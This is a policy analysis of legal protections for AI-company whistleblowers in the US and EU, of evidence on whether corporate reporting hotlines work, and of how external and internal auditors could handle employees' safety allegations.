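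New York employees lost less than this suggests, because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects private-sector workers who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers former employees and some independent contractors, and the danger does not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, but before going to a public body they must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer. In some respects, section 740 protects an AI engineer in New York more broadly than SB 53 protects one in California, but it does not require companies to provide an anonymous channel or monthly updates.

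Illinois kept the whistleblower rules in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies California's definition of a covered employee, its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and its rules on the anonymous channel. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the recipients of protected disclosures.

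The Illinois act leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof, attorney's fees and temporary court orders, and it creates no private right to sue. An employee would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, SB 315 amended that act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. Since 2025, the Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

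Two details of the Illinois law could cause problems. First, it does not require companies to write or follow a safety framework until 1 January 2028, so breaching a voluntary framework during 2027 will not by itself violate the act. Second, the legislature meant to keep covered employees' reports out of public records requests, but the exemption refers to reports made under section 30, which has nothing to do with reporting. The whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court may treat this as an obvious slip, but employees will want the legislature to correct it.

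### The EU directive and the AI Act

Directive 2019/1937 requires companies in the European Union with at least 50 workers to set up an internal channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. National laws put these rules into effect and can offer more protection.

The directive covers a much wider group of people than SB 53. It includes employees, part-time workers, contractors and suppliers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the EU's AI law. A tester at an outside firm could be protected if she reports what she learned while doing work for an AI company. If a whistleblower suffers a detriment after a protected report, the court presumes that it was retaliation, and the employer must justify it. Contracts cannot waive these rights.

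A whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach of the EU law that the directive covers. A "breach" includes conduct that complies with the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose.

Since 2 August 2026, the directive has covered infringements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), national authorities and the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act on the same date. Before then, people who reported a breach of the Act had no automatic protection. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that Karl Koch of AIWI argued the directive's coverage of product safety might already protect some of them. Some countries may be late in updating their national laws.

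The AI Office has its own reporting tool. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of other AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the whistleblower within 14 working days whether it has the power to handle the case. It should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

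An American employee can use the tool, but she may have no protection if she does. AIWI notes that the directive protects people whose contracts are governed by EU law. California law would be little help, because SB 53's list of recipients includes no foreign authority and section 1102.5 covers only violations of federal, state and local law. She would have to rely on the AI Office keeping her identity secret.

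Under Article 15 of the directive, a whistleblower who goes public has protection in two situations. The first is that she reported to an authority, with or without an internal report beforehand, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The second is that she has reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
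- reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation;
- an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

An AI engineer who believes a company will release a dangerous model next week might rely on the first of these reasons. She would still need to connect the danger to a breach, and a court would later judge whether her belief was reasonable.

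### US federal law

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers remedies to people who report violations of securities law, including double back pay and the right to sue directly in federal court. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these remedies are available only to people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because the act's definition of a whistleblower requires it. Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, did not qualify because the company dismissed him after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations but before he told the SEC.

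The government had argued that this reading would not protect auditors, lawyers and others who must report internally first. The Court answered that the act would protect them as soon as they also reported to the SEC. An employee who has reported to the SEC may be protected even if the company fires her for an internal report, provided that the securities laws require or protect that report.

An AI company employee who reports only to a manager, a hotline or the board does not qualify for Dodd-Frank's remedies. She must also suspect a violation of securities law, such as a lie to investors about a model's safety. Releasing a dangerous model is not in itself such a violation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects some internal reports, but mainly at listed companies.

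A bill in Congress would close much of the gap. Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. Bullock and Arnold explain that it would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one had broken a law. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal model weights, and employees could not waive the protection by contract. According to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 1792*, employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and could win reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliated.

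The bill is not law. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed it with the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which received it the day it was introduced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says 22 groups have written to the committee's chairman in favour of the bill, so a lack of support is not the obvious obstacle. Congress could also weaken employees' position by overriding state AI laws, which Cooley reports the White House has urged it to do. Any federal law that did so would override SB 53.

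### Private auditors and evaluators as recipients

The table compares these laws and adds whether an employee has protection when she takes her concern to a private auditor or evaluator.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Private auditor or evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of the transparency act | Attorney General; federal authority; a superior; another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | Not listed |
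| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of law or regulation | Government or law enforcement agency; a superior; an employee who can investigate or correct the problem; a public inquiry | Not listed |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nobody | No whistleblower provision | No whistleblower provision | Not listed |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees; some contractors | Violations; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor; a public body | Not listed |
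| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but for violations of the Illinois act | As in SB 53, plus the state emergency management agency | Not listed |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, suppliers and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | Internal channel; competent authority; AI Office; the public under strict conditions | Only if it receives reports on the company's behalf |
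| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | Violations of securities law | The SEC | Not listed |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees | Serious dangers from AI, security weaknesses and violations | Government officials; people inside the company | Not listed |

None of the American laws in the table lists a private auditor or evaluator as a recipient of protected reports. Even Illinois, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, does not list the auditor. In California, the clearest way around this would be for a company to hire an outside firm to run its anonymous channel, since a report to that firm would arguably be a report to the company. Otherwise, an employee who sends test results to an evaluator such as METR has no protection under SB 53 or section 1102.5. The company can also keep a rule against sending them, because these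 laws override only rules that block reports to the recipients they list.

The EU directive's introductory text names auditors, along with outside lawyers and trade union representatives, among the third parties a company may authorise to receive reports. A confidential conversation with an auditor the company has not authorised falls outside the directive's categories of internal report, external report and public disclosure. The directive could therefore protect an employee who gives a test result to a newspaper in an emergency, but not one who gives it privately to such an auditor to check.

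Legislators have some reason not to protect reports made to evaluators. A government agency has legal duties when handling confidential information, while anyone can call themselves an AI evaluator, including someone who works with a competitor. A statute could address this by protecting such reports only when a regulator has approved the evaluator, but none of these laws does so.

### One release decision in California, Texas and Ireland

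Suppose an engineer at a large California AI company finds that a new model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, and that users can easily bypass its safeguards. Under the company's safety framework, management decides whether safeguards are good enough. Management reads her results, approves the release and describes the tests honestly in public. Assume this breaks no American law. She raises her objection with her manager, then reports the decision to a public authority, and the company fires her.

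In California, an employee's protection depends on her job. If she tests models for dangerous capabilities, she is a covered employee, and SB 53 protects her reports to her manager and the Attorney General. Her test results help show that she had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger. If she designs the product's interface and saw the results in a meeting, she has to rely on section 1102.5, which requires a suspected violation. She might persuade a court that she reasonably thought the release breached the framework, but this becomes harder the more discretion the framework gives management.

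Now suppose she works in the company's office in Texas. The Texas Whistleblower Act covers only public employees. Private employers can generally dismiss staff at will, and the state courts' main exception is for people dismissed solely for refusing to commit a crime. She did not refuse to commit a crime, so that exception would not protect her. Going to the SEC would not help either, because she has no securities violation to report. She could argue that SB 53 applies because the company made its decisions in California. Cooley notes that the transparency act sets no express territorial limit, but that California courts generally presume state law does not apply outside the state. Her chances look poor, and of the three engineers she would gain the most from the federal bill.

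In Ireland, her job title matters much less. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so she may have reasonable grounds to believe that the release breaches EU law even if it is lawful in California. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* confirms that the directive protects reports of such breaches from 2 August 2026. She also has a simpler argument, because Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers information that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no one broke a law. She can report to her employer, to the AI Office, or to Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who passes reports to the right authority. If she wins an unfair dismissal claim, she can receive up to five years' pay.

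If she had gone to a private evaluator instead, she would have had no protection under the Californian statutes or in Texas. Irish law might still protect her, because the 2014 act has a residual category for disclosures to anyone else. Its conditions are close to the directive's conditions for going public, but it does not appear to require that the information become public. She would need to show, for example, that she reasonably believed the release was an imminent danger to the public interest.

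## Do internal reporting channels find and fix misconduct?

In other industries, tips from staff uncover a large share of the misconduct that companies find. The evidence that companies then fix the problem is weaker, and AI companies publish almost no data on either question.

### Who uncovers fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, in which people enriched themselves by misusing their employer's money or property. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds. Internal audit came next with 15%, and external audit exposed at most 3%. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds.

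Dyck, Morse and Zingales reached a similar conclusion in 2010. According to Soltes's *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), they showed that employees detect and report misconduct more often than auditors, analysts or the media do. Both studies start from misconduct that came to light, so neither can show how many frauds went undetected or how many accurate reports companies ignored.

Some whistleblowers told a person instead of using a formal mechanism such as a hotline, and 32% of them went first to their direct supervisor. Formal mechanisms seem to help. At organisations that had one, the median fraud lasted 11 months and cost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at those without. Some of this difference probably comes from other controls, because an organisation that sets up a hotline is also more likely to check its accounts carefully.

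Tips often come late. Frauds exposed by a tip had already lasted a median of 12 months, compared with 7 months for those caught by automated transaction monitoring. An employer can still dismiss an embezzler after a year and try to recover the money, but a warning about a model's safeguards is much less useful a year after the model's release.

### A field test of corporate hotlines

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested whether hotlines work. He drew a random sample of 250 large US listed companies and sent nearly all of them four anonymous inquiries about possible bribery, accounting manipulation, harassment and discrimination. He also tried the phone and web hotlines, except at 19 companies, some of which put their contact details behind a staff login.

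One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a broken link or an email address that rejected messages. At one company, an employee used caller ID to call back someone who had called anonymously. Another accepted anonymous reports only from company email accounts. Thirteen percent of the companies discouraged anonymity in their codes of conduct, and companies with more regulatory violations in the previous three years were more likely to do so.

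Once a report got through, over 90% of companies replied in good time, which counts against the view that most hotlines exist only for show. The quality of the replies is less certain. The bribery inquiry concerned a city council member who could influence zoning decisions and wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer without asking for more facts, about half said to go ahead and the rest said it would be improper.

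Soltes thought his focus on larger companies probably made hotlines look better than they are. For legal reasons, he also worded the inquiries so that companies could not start a costly investigation. His results therefore show whether companies answer, but show little about how well they investigate.

A company can answer its hotline and still fail to investigate. Soltes cites an audit manager at the security company ADT, who wrote that its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year but that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. The company overlooked at least seven calls about one scheme over two years. It lost more than $100,000, but acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. At Wells Fargo, officers took no action after many hotline reports that staff were opening fraudulent customer accounts.

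There is less evidence on how often reports lead to a remedy. CFO describes an older study of nearly 200,000 reports at 500 organisations, conducted by an association of security executives and a company that sold hotlines. The organisations considered 65% of the reports serious enough to investigate, and 46% led to some action. That action could be anything from a warning to a dismissal, and may not have solved the problem.

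### Do more reports mean more misconduct?

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US listed companies. They found that companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. Managers may expect the opposite if they read a rise in reports as a sign that misconduct is increasing.

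Stubben and Welch's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of an earlier draft of their paper, reports that a company whose use of its internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer material lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in total settlements. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that heavier use of internal channels led to more reports to regulators.

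Companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, even though more misconduct should produce more of both. One explanation is that reports let managers deal with problems before anyone sues. Another is that well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, in which case the reports themselves may do little. The draft gives some support to the second explanation, because companies with weaker corporate governance used their reporting systems less. The study can't show what a company gains by setting up a hotline, since every company in it already had one.

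Most of the reports have little in common with a warning about a dangerous model. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16% business integrity, 12% misuse of company assets and 8% workplace safety. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, although US law first required listed companies to have these channels for accounting complaints. A hotline that handles harassment complaints well may still have no experience with a rare, technical allegation against senior people.

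### Two figures that AI staff often hear

Groups that advise AI employees often quote two figures. The first is that about 75% of people who successfully blew the whistle to the SEC had reported internally first. AIWI attributes this figure to SEC data from 2021.

A whistleblower counts as "successful" here if the SEC paid them an award, which it does when original information leads to an enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. From 2014, the SEC's annual reports gave the share of award-winning insiders who had first reported internally. Platt (2023) noticed in *Going Dark(er)* that the 2022 report dropped this statistic without explanation. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) also omits it, so the figure people quote is about five years old.

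The SEC award data also cover few people. By the end of fiscal year 2021 the SEC had made awards to only 214 individuals, some of them outsiders. SEC (2019) reported only eight award recipients that year, seven of whom had raised their concerns with the company. The SEC may also pay a larger award to someone who used an internal channel, which gives whistleblowers a reason to use one.

The 75% figure is some evidence that insiders often report to their employer first, but it doesn't measure how often internal reporting works. Employees whose company fixed the problem usually had no reason to contact the SEC, so award winners are mostly people whose internal reports did not resolve it.

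The second figure is that over 90% of retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. AIWI has published two versions of it, which cover different groups of cases. In December 2025, it wrote that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented involved people who first reported internally. In January 2026, it cited research by Kohn and colleagues as finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Stephen Kohn is a lawyer for SEC whistleblowers and leads the National Whistleblower Center, which advises insiders to be very cautious about internal channels.

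Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show that internal reporting is riskier. Suppose 900 employees report misconduct to their company and 100 report it only to a regulator. If one in ten in each group suffers retaliation, internal reporters will make up 90 of the 100 retaliation cases, although both routes are equally risky.

To compare the risks, we need to know what share of all whistleblowers report internally. It is tempting to use the SEC's 75%. If internal reporters were 75% of whistleblowers and 90% of retaliation cases, their risk would be three times as high as other people's:

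(90 ÷ 75) ÷ (10 ÷ 25) = 3

But the 75% describes only award winners. If the share among all whistleblowers is 90%, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1, which means no extra risk.

Employees have better reasons to be cautious about reporting internally. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, which make it harder for an employer to punish the person who reported, whereas an employee who tells her manager has identified herself. Someone who reports only internally also can't use the Dodd-Frank Act's remedies if the company retaliates. AIWI advises employees with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before they report internally, which is sensible whatever the true ratio is.

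### What is known about AI companies

No frontier AI company had published a measure of its internal reporting channel's performance by June 2026. Anthropic came closest when, according to AIWI, it informally shared some information about its channel's use in a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy with METR. Anthropic has since committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews. AIWI says if Anthropic published usage and outcome reports, it would be the first AI company to do so.

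Companies have disclosed more about how their channels are set up than about their results. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said its whistleblowing function could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. xAI said its function needed management's approval to open an investigation, and its policy did not provide for anonymous reports. Neither answer shows how many people used the channel or what happened to those people.

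AIWI's interviews with insiders found both distrust and poor awareness of the channels. One insider expected subtle, indirect consequences for using them rather than dismissal. People willing to talk to a whistleblower support group may be more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews can't show how common distrust is. They do suggest that companies checking for retaliation should look for more than dismissals, because a count of retaliation cases may miss someone who loses interesting projects after making a report.

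### How to read a low number of reports

Suppose an AI company with 3,000 staff receives 12 reports in a year. To judge whether this is low, it needs a benchmark. The hotline provider NAVEX publishes annual benchmarking reports, but for illustration assume that similar companies receive 1.5 reports per 100 employees a year. The company should then expect:

3,000 ÷ 100 × 1.5 = 45 reports

If its reports followed the pattern Stubben and Welch found, about 25 would concern personnel matters and 7 would concern business integrity. It would receive an accounting report only about once every three years.

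The company's 12 reports are too far below the benchmark of 45 to be chance, but the count alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The count depends on how many problems staff notice and what share of them they report. If staff noticed 40 problems and reported 30% of them, the company would get 12 reports and would have unusually little misconduct. It would also get 12 if staff noticed 150 problems and reported 8%, but then it would never hear about the other 138. Staff might also be taking problems to their managers, who don't log them, or the benchmark might come from industries with very different workforces.

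According to an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), many executive teams told compliance officers that their goal was zero reports. A company can easily achieve this by not telling staff about the channel or making them uncomfortable using it.

Report counts are even less useful for rare, serious concerns. If a working channel would receive an average of one report a year about a dangerous release, and reports arrive independently, it still has a 37% chance of receiving none in a given year. A company can therefore learn little about whether its channel works from a year without such a report.

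To separate the two explanations, a company can run an anonymous survey that asks staff whether they saw misconduct in the past year and whether they reported it. If 5% of the 3,000 saw something, that is 150 people, and 12 reports would mean that very few of them came forward. The survey should also ask about safety concerns. Other measures can support the result:

| Measure | If there are few problems | If staff don't trust the channel |
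|---|---|---|
| Staff who say they saw misconduct | Few | As many as elsewhere, or more |
| Share of those staff who reported it | Normal | Low |
| Staff who know how to report and expect a fair response | Most | Few |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | Normal | High |
| Problems that auditors, regulators or journalists find first | Few | Many, including some that staff already knew about |
| Reporters who leave or lose responsibilities within a year | About as many as among their colleagues | More than among their colleagues |

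AIWI recommends tracking several of these, including anonymity, retaliation and reporters' satisfaction with the process. With only 12 reports, one or two cases can change a percentage a lot, so a company should combine several years of data. It should also have someone send test reports, as Soltes did, to find broken links and unanswered messages. He suggests the FBI could run such tests before prosecutors give a company credit for its hotline.

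To show whether it fixes the problems it finds, the company should also record how many allegations investigators confirm, how long investigations take, what it changes as a result and whether the same problem returns. For a safety concern, the most useful measure is whether someone with the power to delay the release considered it before the release date. The company could also record how often a concern led to another test, a stronger safeguard or a delay. A low number could mean that the company ignores its staff or that the concerns were mistaken, so an independent reviewer could check whether the company had sound reasons for rejecting a sample of them.

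## Should allegations go to external auditors?

An external auditor could receive allegations directly from staff, learn of serious ones from the company, investigate them, or check the whistleblowing channel, for example by reviewing whether the company had sound reasons for rejecting employees' concerns. Auditors are well placed to check the channel and to learn of serious allegations from the company. They are a poor first choice for an employee with a concern, at least until the law protects people who report to them.

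### Four jobs for an auditor

The table assumes that the auditor is an outside evaluator with expertise in AI, and that the company hires and pays it.

| Job | Independence | Competence | Confidentiality | Power to obtain evidence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving allegations from staff | Separate from the accused managers, but the company is its client | Good on technical matters, poor on harassment or fraud | Can hide the reporter's name, but she may break company rules by sending documents | Only what the reporter sends | Can only pass the allegation on |
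| Learning of serious allegations from the company | Depends on who decides what to pass on | Good if the allegation affects the auditor's own work | Doesn't need the reporter's name | Can ask questions under its contract | Can qualify or withhold its conclusions |
| Investigating allegations | Weak if managers hire it, or if its own earlier work is in question | Needs lawyers and technical experts together | Difficult, because interviews often reveal who reported | Whatever the contract gives it | Can recommend, but the board decides |
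| Checking that the channel works | Good if outside directors choose it | Mostly ordinary audit skills | Can work from files without names | Good if it chooses which cases to examine | Can report failures to the board and the public |

Reporting directly to an external auditor appeals to employees because the auditor doesn't work for the manager they accuse. Suppose a safety tester believes her manager deleted unfavourable test results. The auditor would understand why the results matter, but it has no authority to preserve the company's records, discipline the manager or delay the model's release, so it would have to pass her allegation to someone who does. It would also receive many reports outside its expertise, since more than half of ordinary hotline reports concern personnel matters.

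If the company, rather than the tester, passes the allegation to the auditor, the tester can stay within a channel that the law protects. The auditor needs to know because it can't vouch for a company's test results if someone has credibly alleged that a manager deleted some of them. But people close to the accused may decide what to pass on. A company can reduce this risk by defining in advance which kinds of allegation count as serious and by letting the auditor read the complaint log with the names removed.

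An investigation requires more of the auditor than the other jobs do. The company may need both a law firm to interview the manager and preserve his messages, and an evaluator to judge whether the missing results would have changed the release decision. An evaluator that approved the model's safeguards last year shouldn't investigate an allegation that they were inadequate, because it has a reason to defend its approval.

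An auditor could check the whistleblowing channel by sampling closed cases, submitting test reports, and comparing the complaint log with what the board received. This requires little access to models. In its June 2026 assessment, the Future of Life Institute credited no frontier AI company with such a check. However, an annual check does not help an employee whose report is stalled now.

### Section 10A, the closest legal model

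Financial auditors of listed companies already have a legal duty to pursue signs of wrongdoing. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out a chain of steps that can end at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The text in the U.S. Code works as follows:

1. The auditor detects, "or otherwise becomes aware of", information that an illegal act has or may have occurred. An employee's tip could be enough. The act can break any law or regulation, including one that has nothing to do with accounting.
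2. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. If so, it considers the possible effect on the financial statements, including fines, penalties and damages.
3. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor informs the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable. It also makes sure that the audit committee, or the board if there is no committee, is adequately informed.
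4. The auditor reports directly to the board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the financial statements, that senior managers and the board have not acted in time to put it right, and that it will probably have to resign or depart from its standard audit report as a result.
5. The company must notify the SEC within one business day of the board receiving that report, and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
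6. If no copy arrives in time, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. Resigning does not release it from this duty.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the SEC should hear from the company by Tuesday or from the auditor by Wednesday. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over what it states in that report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send it the report.

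In 2002 Congress made the audit committee, rather than the external auditor, responsible for handling employee complaints. The committee must set up procedures for complaints about accounting and for confidential, anonymous reports from employees, and it can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. The American model combines this complaint channel under the board with an auditor that must act on what it learns.

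The chain would often break if someone used it for AI safety. Suppose an engineer at a listed company tells its financial auditor that a team released a model without a test that the company's safety framework requires. California law makes this a violation for a large developer, so the first three steps apply. But the maximum state penalty is $1 million per violation, and a large developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million:

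1 ÷ 500 = 0.2%

One violation would cost the company less than 0.2% of its revenue. Unless the auditor expects much larger damages, it will probably conclude that the effect on the accounts is immaterial. The matter then goes no further than the audit committee, however dangerous the model is. Section 10A also excludes many private companies, because it covers only those that have registered securities, must file reports with the SEC, or have filed to sell securities to the public.

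### What an AI equivalent would need

An AI version of section 10A would first need a trigger other than a material effect on the accounts. It could require action when a company has released, or is about to release, a model without controlling its severe risks, or has given false information about them. A trigger limited to illegal acts would miss lawful but dangerous decisions, while a broader one would produce more false alarms and require auditors to judge how much risk is too much, which experts often disagree about.

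An AI law would also need firmer deadlines than Section 10A has in the early steps. Section 10A sets a one-business-day deadline at the end of the process, but before that it only requires people to act "as soon as practicable" or in a "timely" way. A company could release a model during that time. An AI law could require managers to answer the auditor within ten days or before the release, whichever comes first.

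Above all, a system for escalating allegations to external auditors would need a public authority to which auditors could take unresolved cases. Otherwise an auditor whom the board ignores can only resign or publish, and its contract may prevent it from publishing. The authority would need technical staff, secure ways to handle evidence, and the power to demand information and restrict a dangerous model. The EU's AI Office comes closest, because the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine it for refusing. In the United States, the California Attorney General can seek penalties for breaching a safety framework, but only after the breach.

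The auditor would need immunity like that in section 10A, so that a company couldn't silence it by threatening to sue. The employee whose tip started the process would also need protection, which section 10A itself does not provide.

### Internal audit as a contact point

A company could get some of these benefits without sending allegations outside. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal audit could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Internal audit could take the case to the board, which could then raise it with management. Internal audit could also advise the engineer on how to protect themselves.

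Schuett argues that staff could trust internal audit with allegations more than other parts of the company because it answers to the board, and that confidentiality is less of a problem because it remains inside the company. He acknowledges that taking allegations is not a typical role for internal audit. It also shares a weakness with other internal channels, since senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent internal auditors. Schuett therefore regards external auditors as an important complement. He also found few candidates with expertise in both AI and internal audit, and no public sign that any frontier AI developer had an internal audit unit.

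*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) examines the practical design choices for this function. Its main text doesn't discuss whistleblowers, but three of the choices would affect how internal audit handled an allegation.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues find the combination most flexible, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Access to the most sensitive material might be limited to the executive. The choice of auditor could also affect the reporter's legal protection. California's statutes protect some reports to a fellow employee with authority to investigate, so a report to an in-house auditor may qualify where a report to an outside contractor would not.

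Audits may also be too slow for some allegations. Internal auditors normally follow an annual plan, and Gomez and colleagues' illustrative plan allots 100 days of work to an audit of how a company tests its models for cyber capabilities. They also describe unscheduled reviews, which take 6 to 8 weeks and could follow events such as a release without the required safety approval. An allegation could start one. But they cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so even one of these reviews could take between a third and a half of that time. If an employee objects to a release planned for next week, the company must decide immediately whether to wait.

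Third, auditors need access to interviews and incident records to check whether people make decisions in the way the company's organisation charts and written policies describe. Gomez and colleagues point to the audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. An auditor who checks an AI company's complaint channel only by reading its policy could miss a similar failure, and would need to speak to people who had used the channel.

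### External audits of the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want external auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. An audit of only the best-known model could miss a riskier one that the company uses internally. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. The last column below applies their descriptions to a single allegation.

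| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What the auditor could do with an allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Test a claim about one model, taking most company statements at face value |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | About $1 million or more | Compare a release decision with records and interviews, but perhaps miss sophisticated fraud |
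| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Examine any decision or system and interview everyone relevant |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Look for deliberate deception by the company itself, using several independent teams |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, so the auditors best equipped to test a claim that executives were hiding something did not yet exist.

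Brundage and colleagues treat whistleblowing as a safeguard against concealment. At the highest levels of their proposal, they recommend protected channels for employees and rewards for people who disclose theft or unaccounted-for computing power. Their description of the levels includes no procedure for handling an employee's allegation, such as who must be told, how soon, or how the auditor should protect the source.

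Such a procedure could make cheaper audits more useful. Suppose a company makes 40 release decisions in a year, one of them based on falsified results, and an auditor picks 5 at random to examine. The chance that the sample includes the falsified one is:

5 ÷ 40 = 12.5%

An auditor who received a specific tip would know which decision to examine. Brundage and colleagues already want auditors to be free to change an audit's scope as problems emerge, so a contract could let them change it in response to an allegation.

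### What Illinois, California and the White House accord ask of auditors

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier AI companies. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, SB 315 requires it to hire an independent auditor every year. The rules address several of the usual worries about auditors:

- The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer other than its fee, which cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law.
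- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.
- The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and Wilson Sonsini notes that these include unredacted versions of what it publishes.
- The auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The developer must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and five years afterwards, according to DLA Piper (2026).

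Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says it covers compliance with the act's obligations and the internal controls for meeting them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* similarly describes it as assessing whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. But Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini mention only the act's requirements for safety frameworks. The act also requires an anonymous complaint channel. The auditor must check that this channel exists and meets the act's rules under the broader reading, but may never look at it under the narrower one.

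The auditor does not receive complaints under either reading. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes two routes for covered employees: the company's anonymous process and the Illinois Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. An annual audit would be much better suited to checking the channel than to responding to an urgent warning.

California's AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would regulate AI auditors but not require audits. Its 2025 text would make auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report an enrolled auditor's misconduct to that agency. The bill would not send complaints about AI companies to auditors, but it could help an employee who alleges that an auditor ignored clear evidence.

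On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) and other press reports, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor and committee could provide the first steps of an escalation process like section 10A's, but the reported terms give the auditor no role in complaints and include no duty to notify a public authority. The accord also has no legal force, so a company could ignore the auditor without breaking any law.

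### Wirecard's auditor and the 2016 warning

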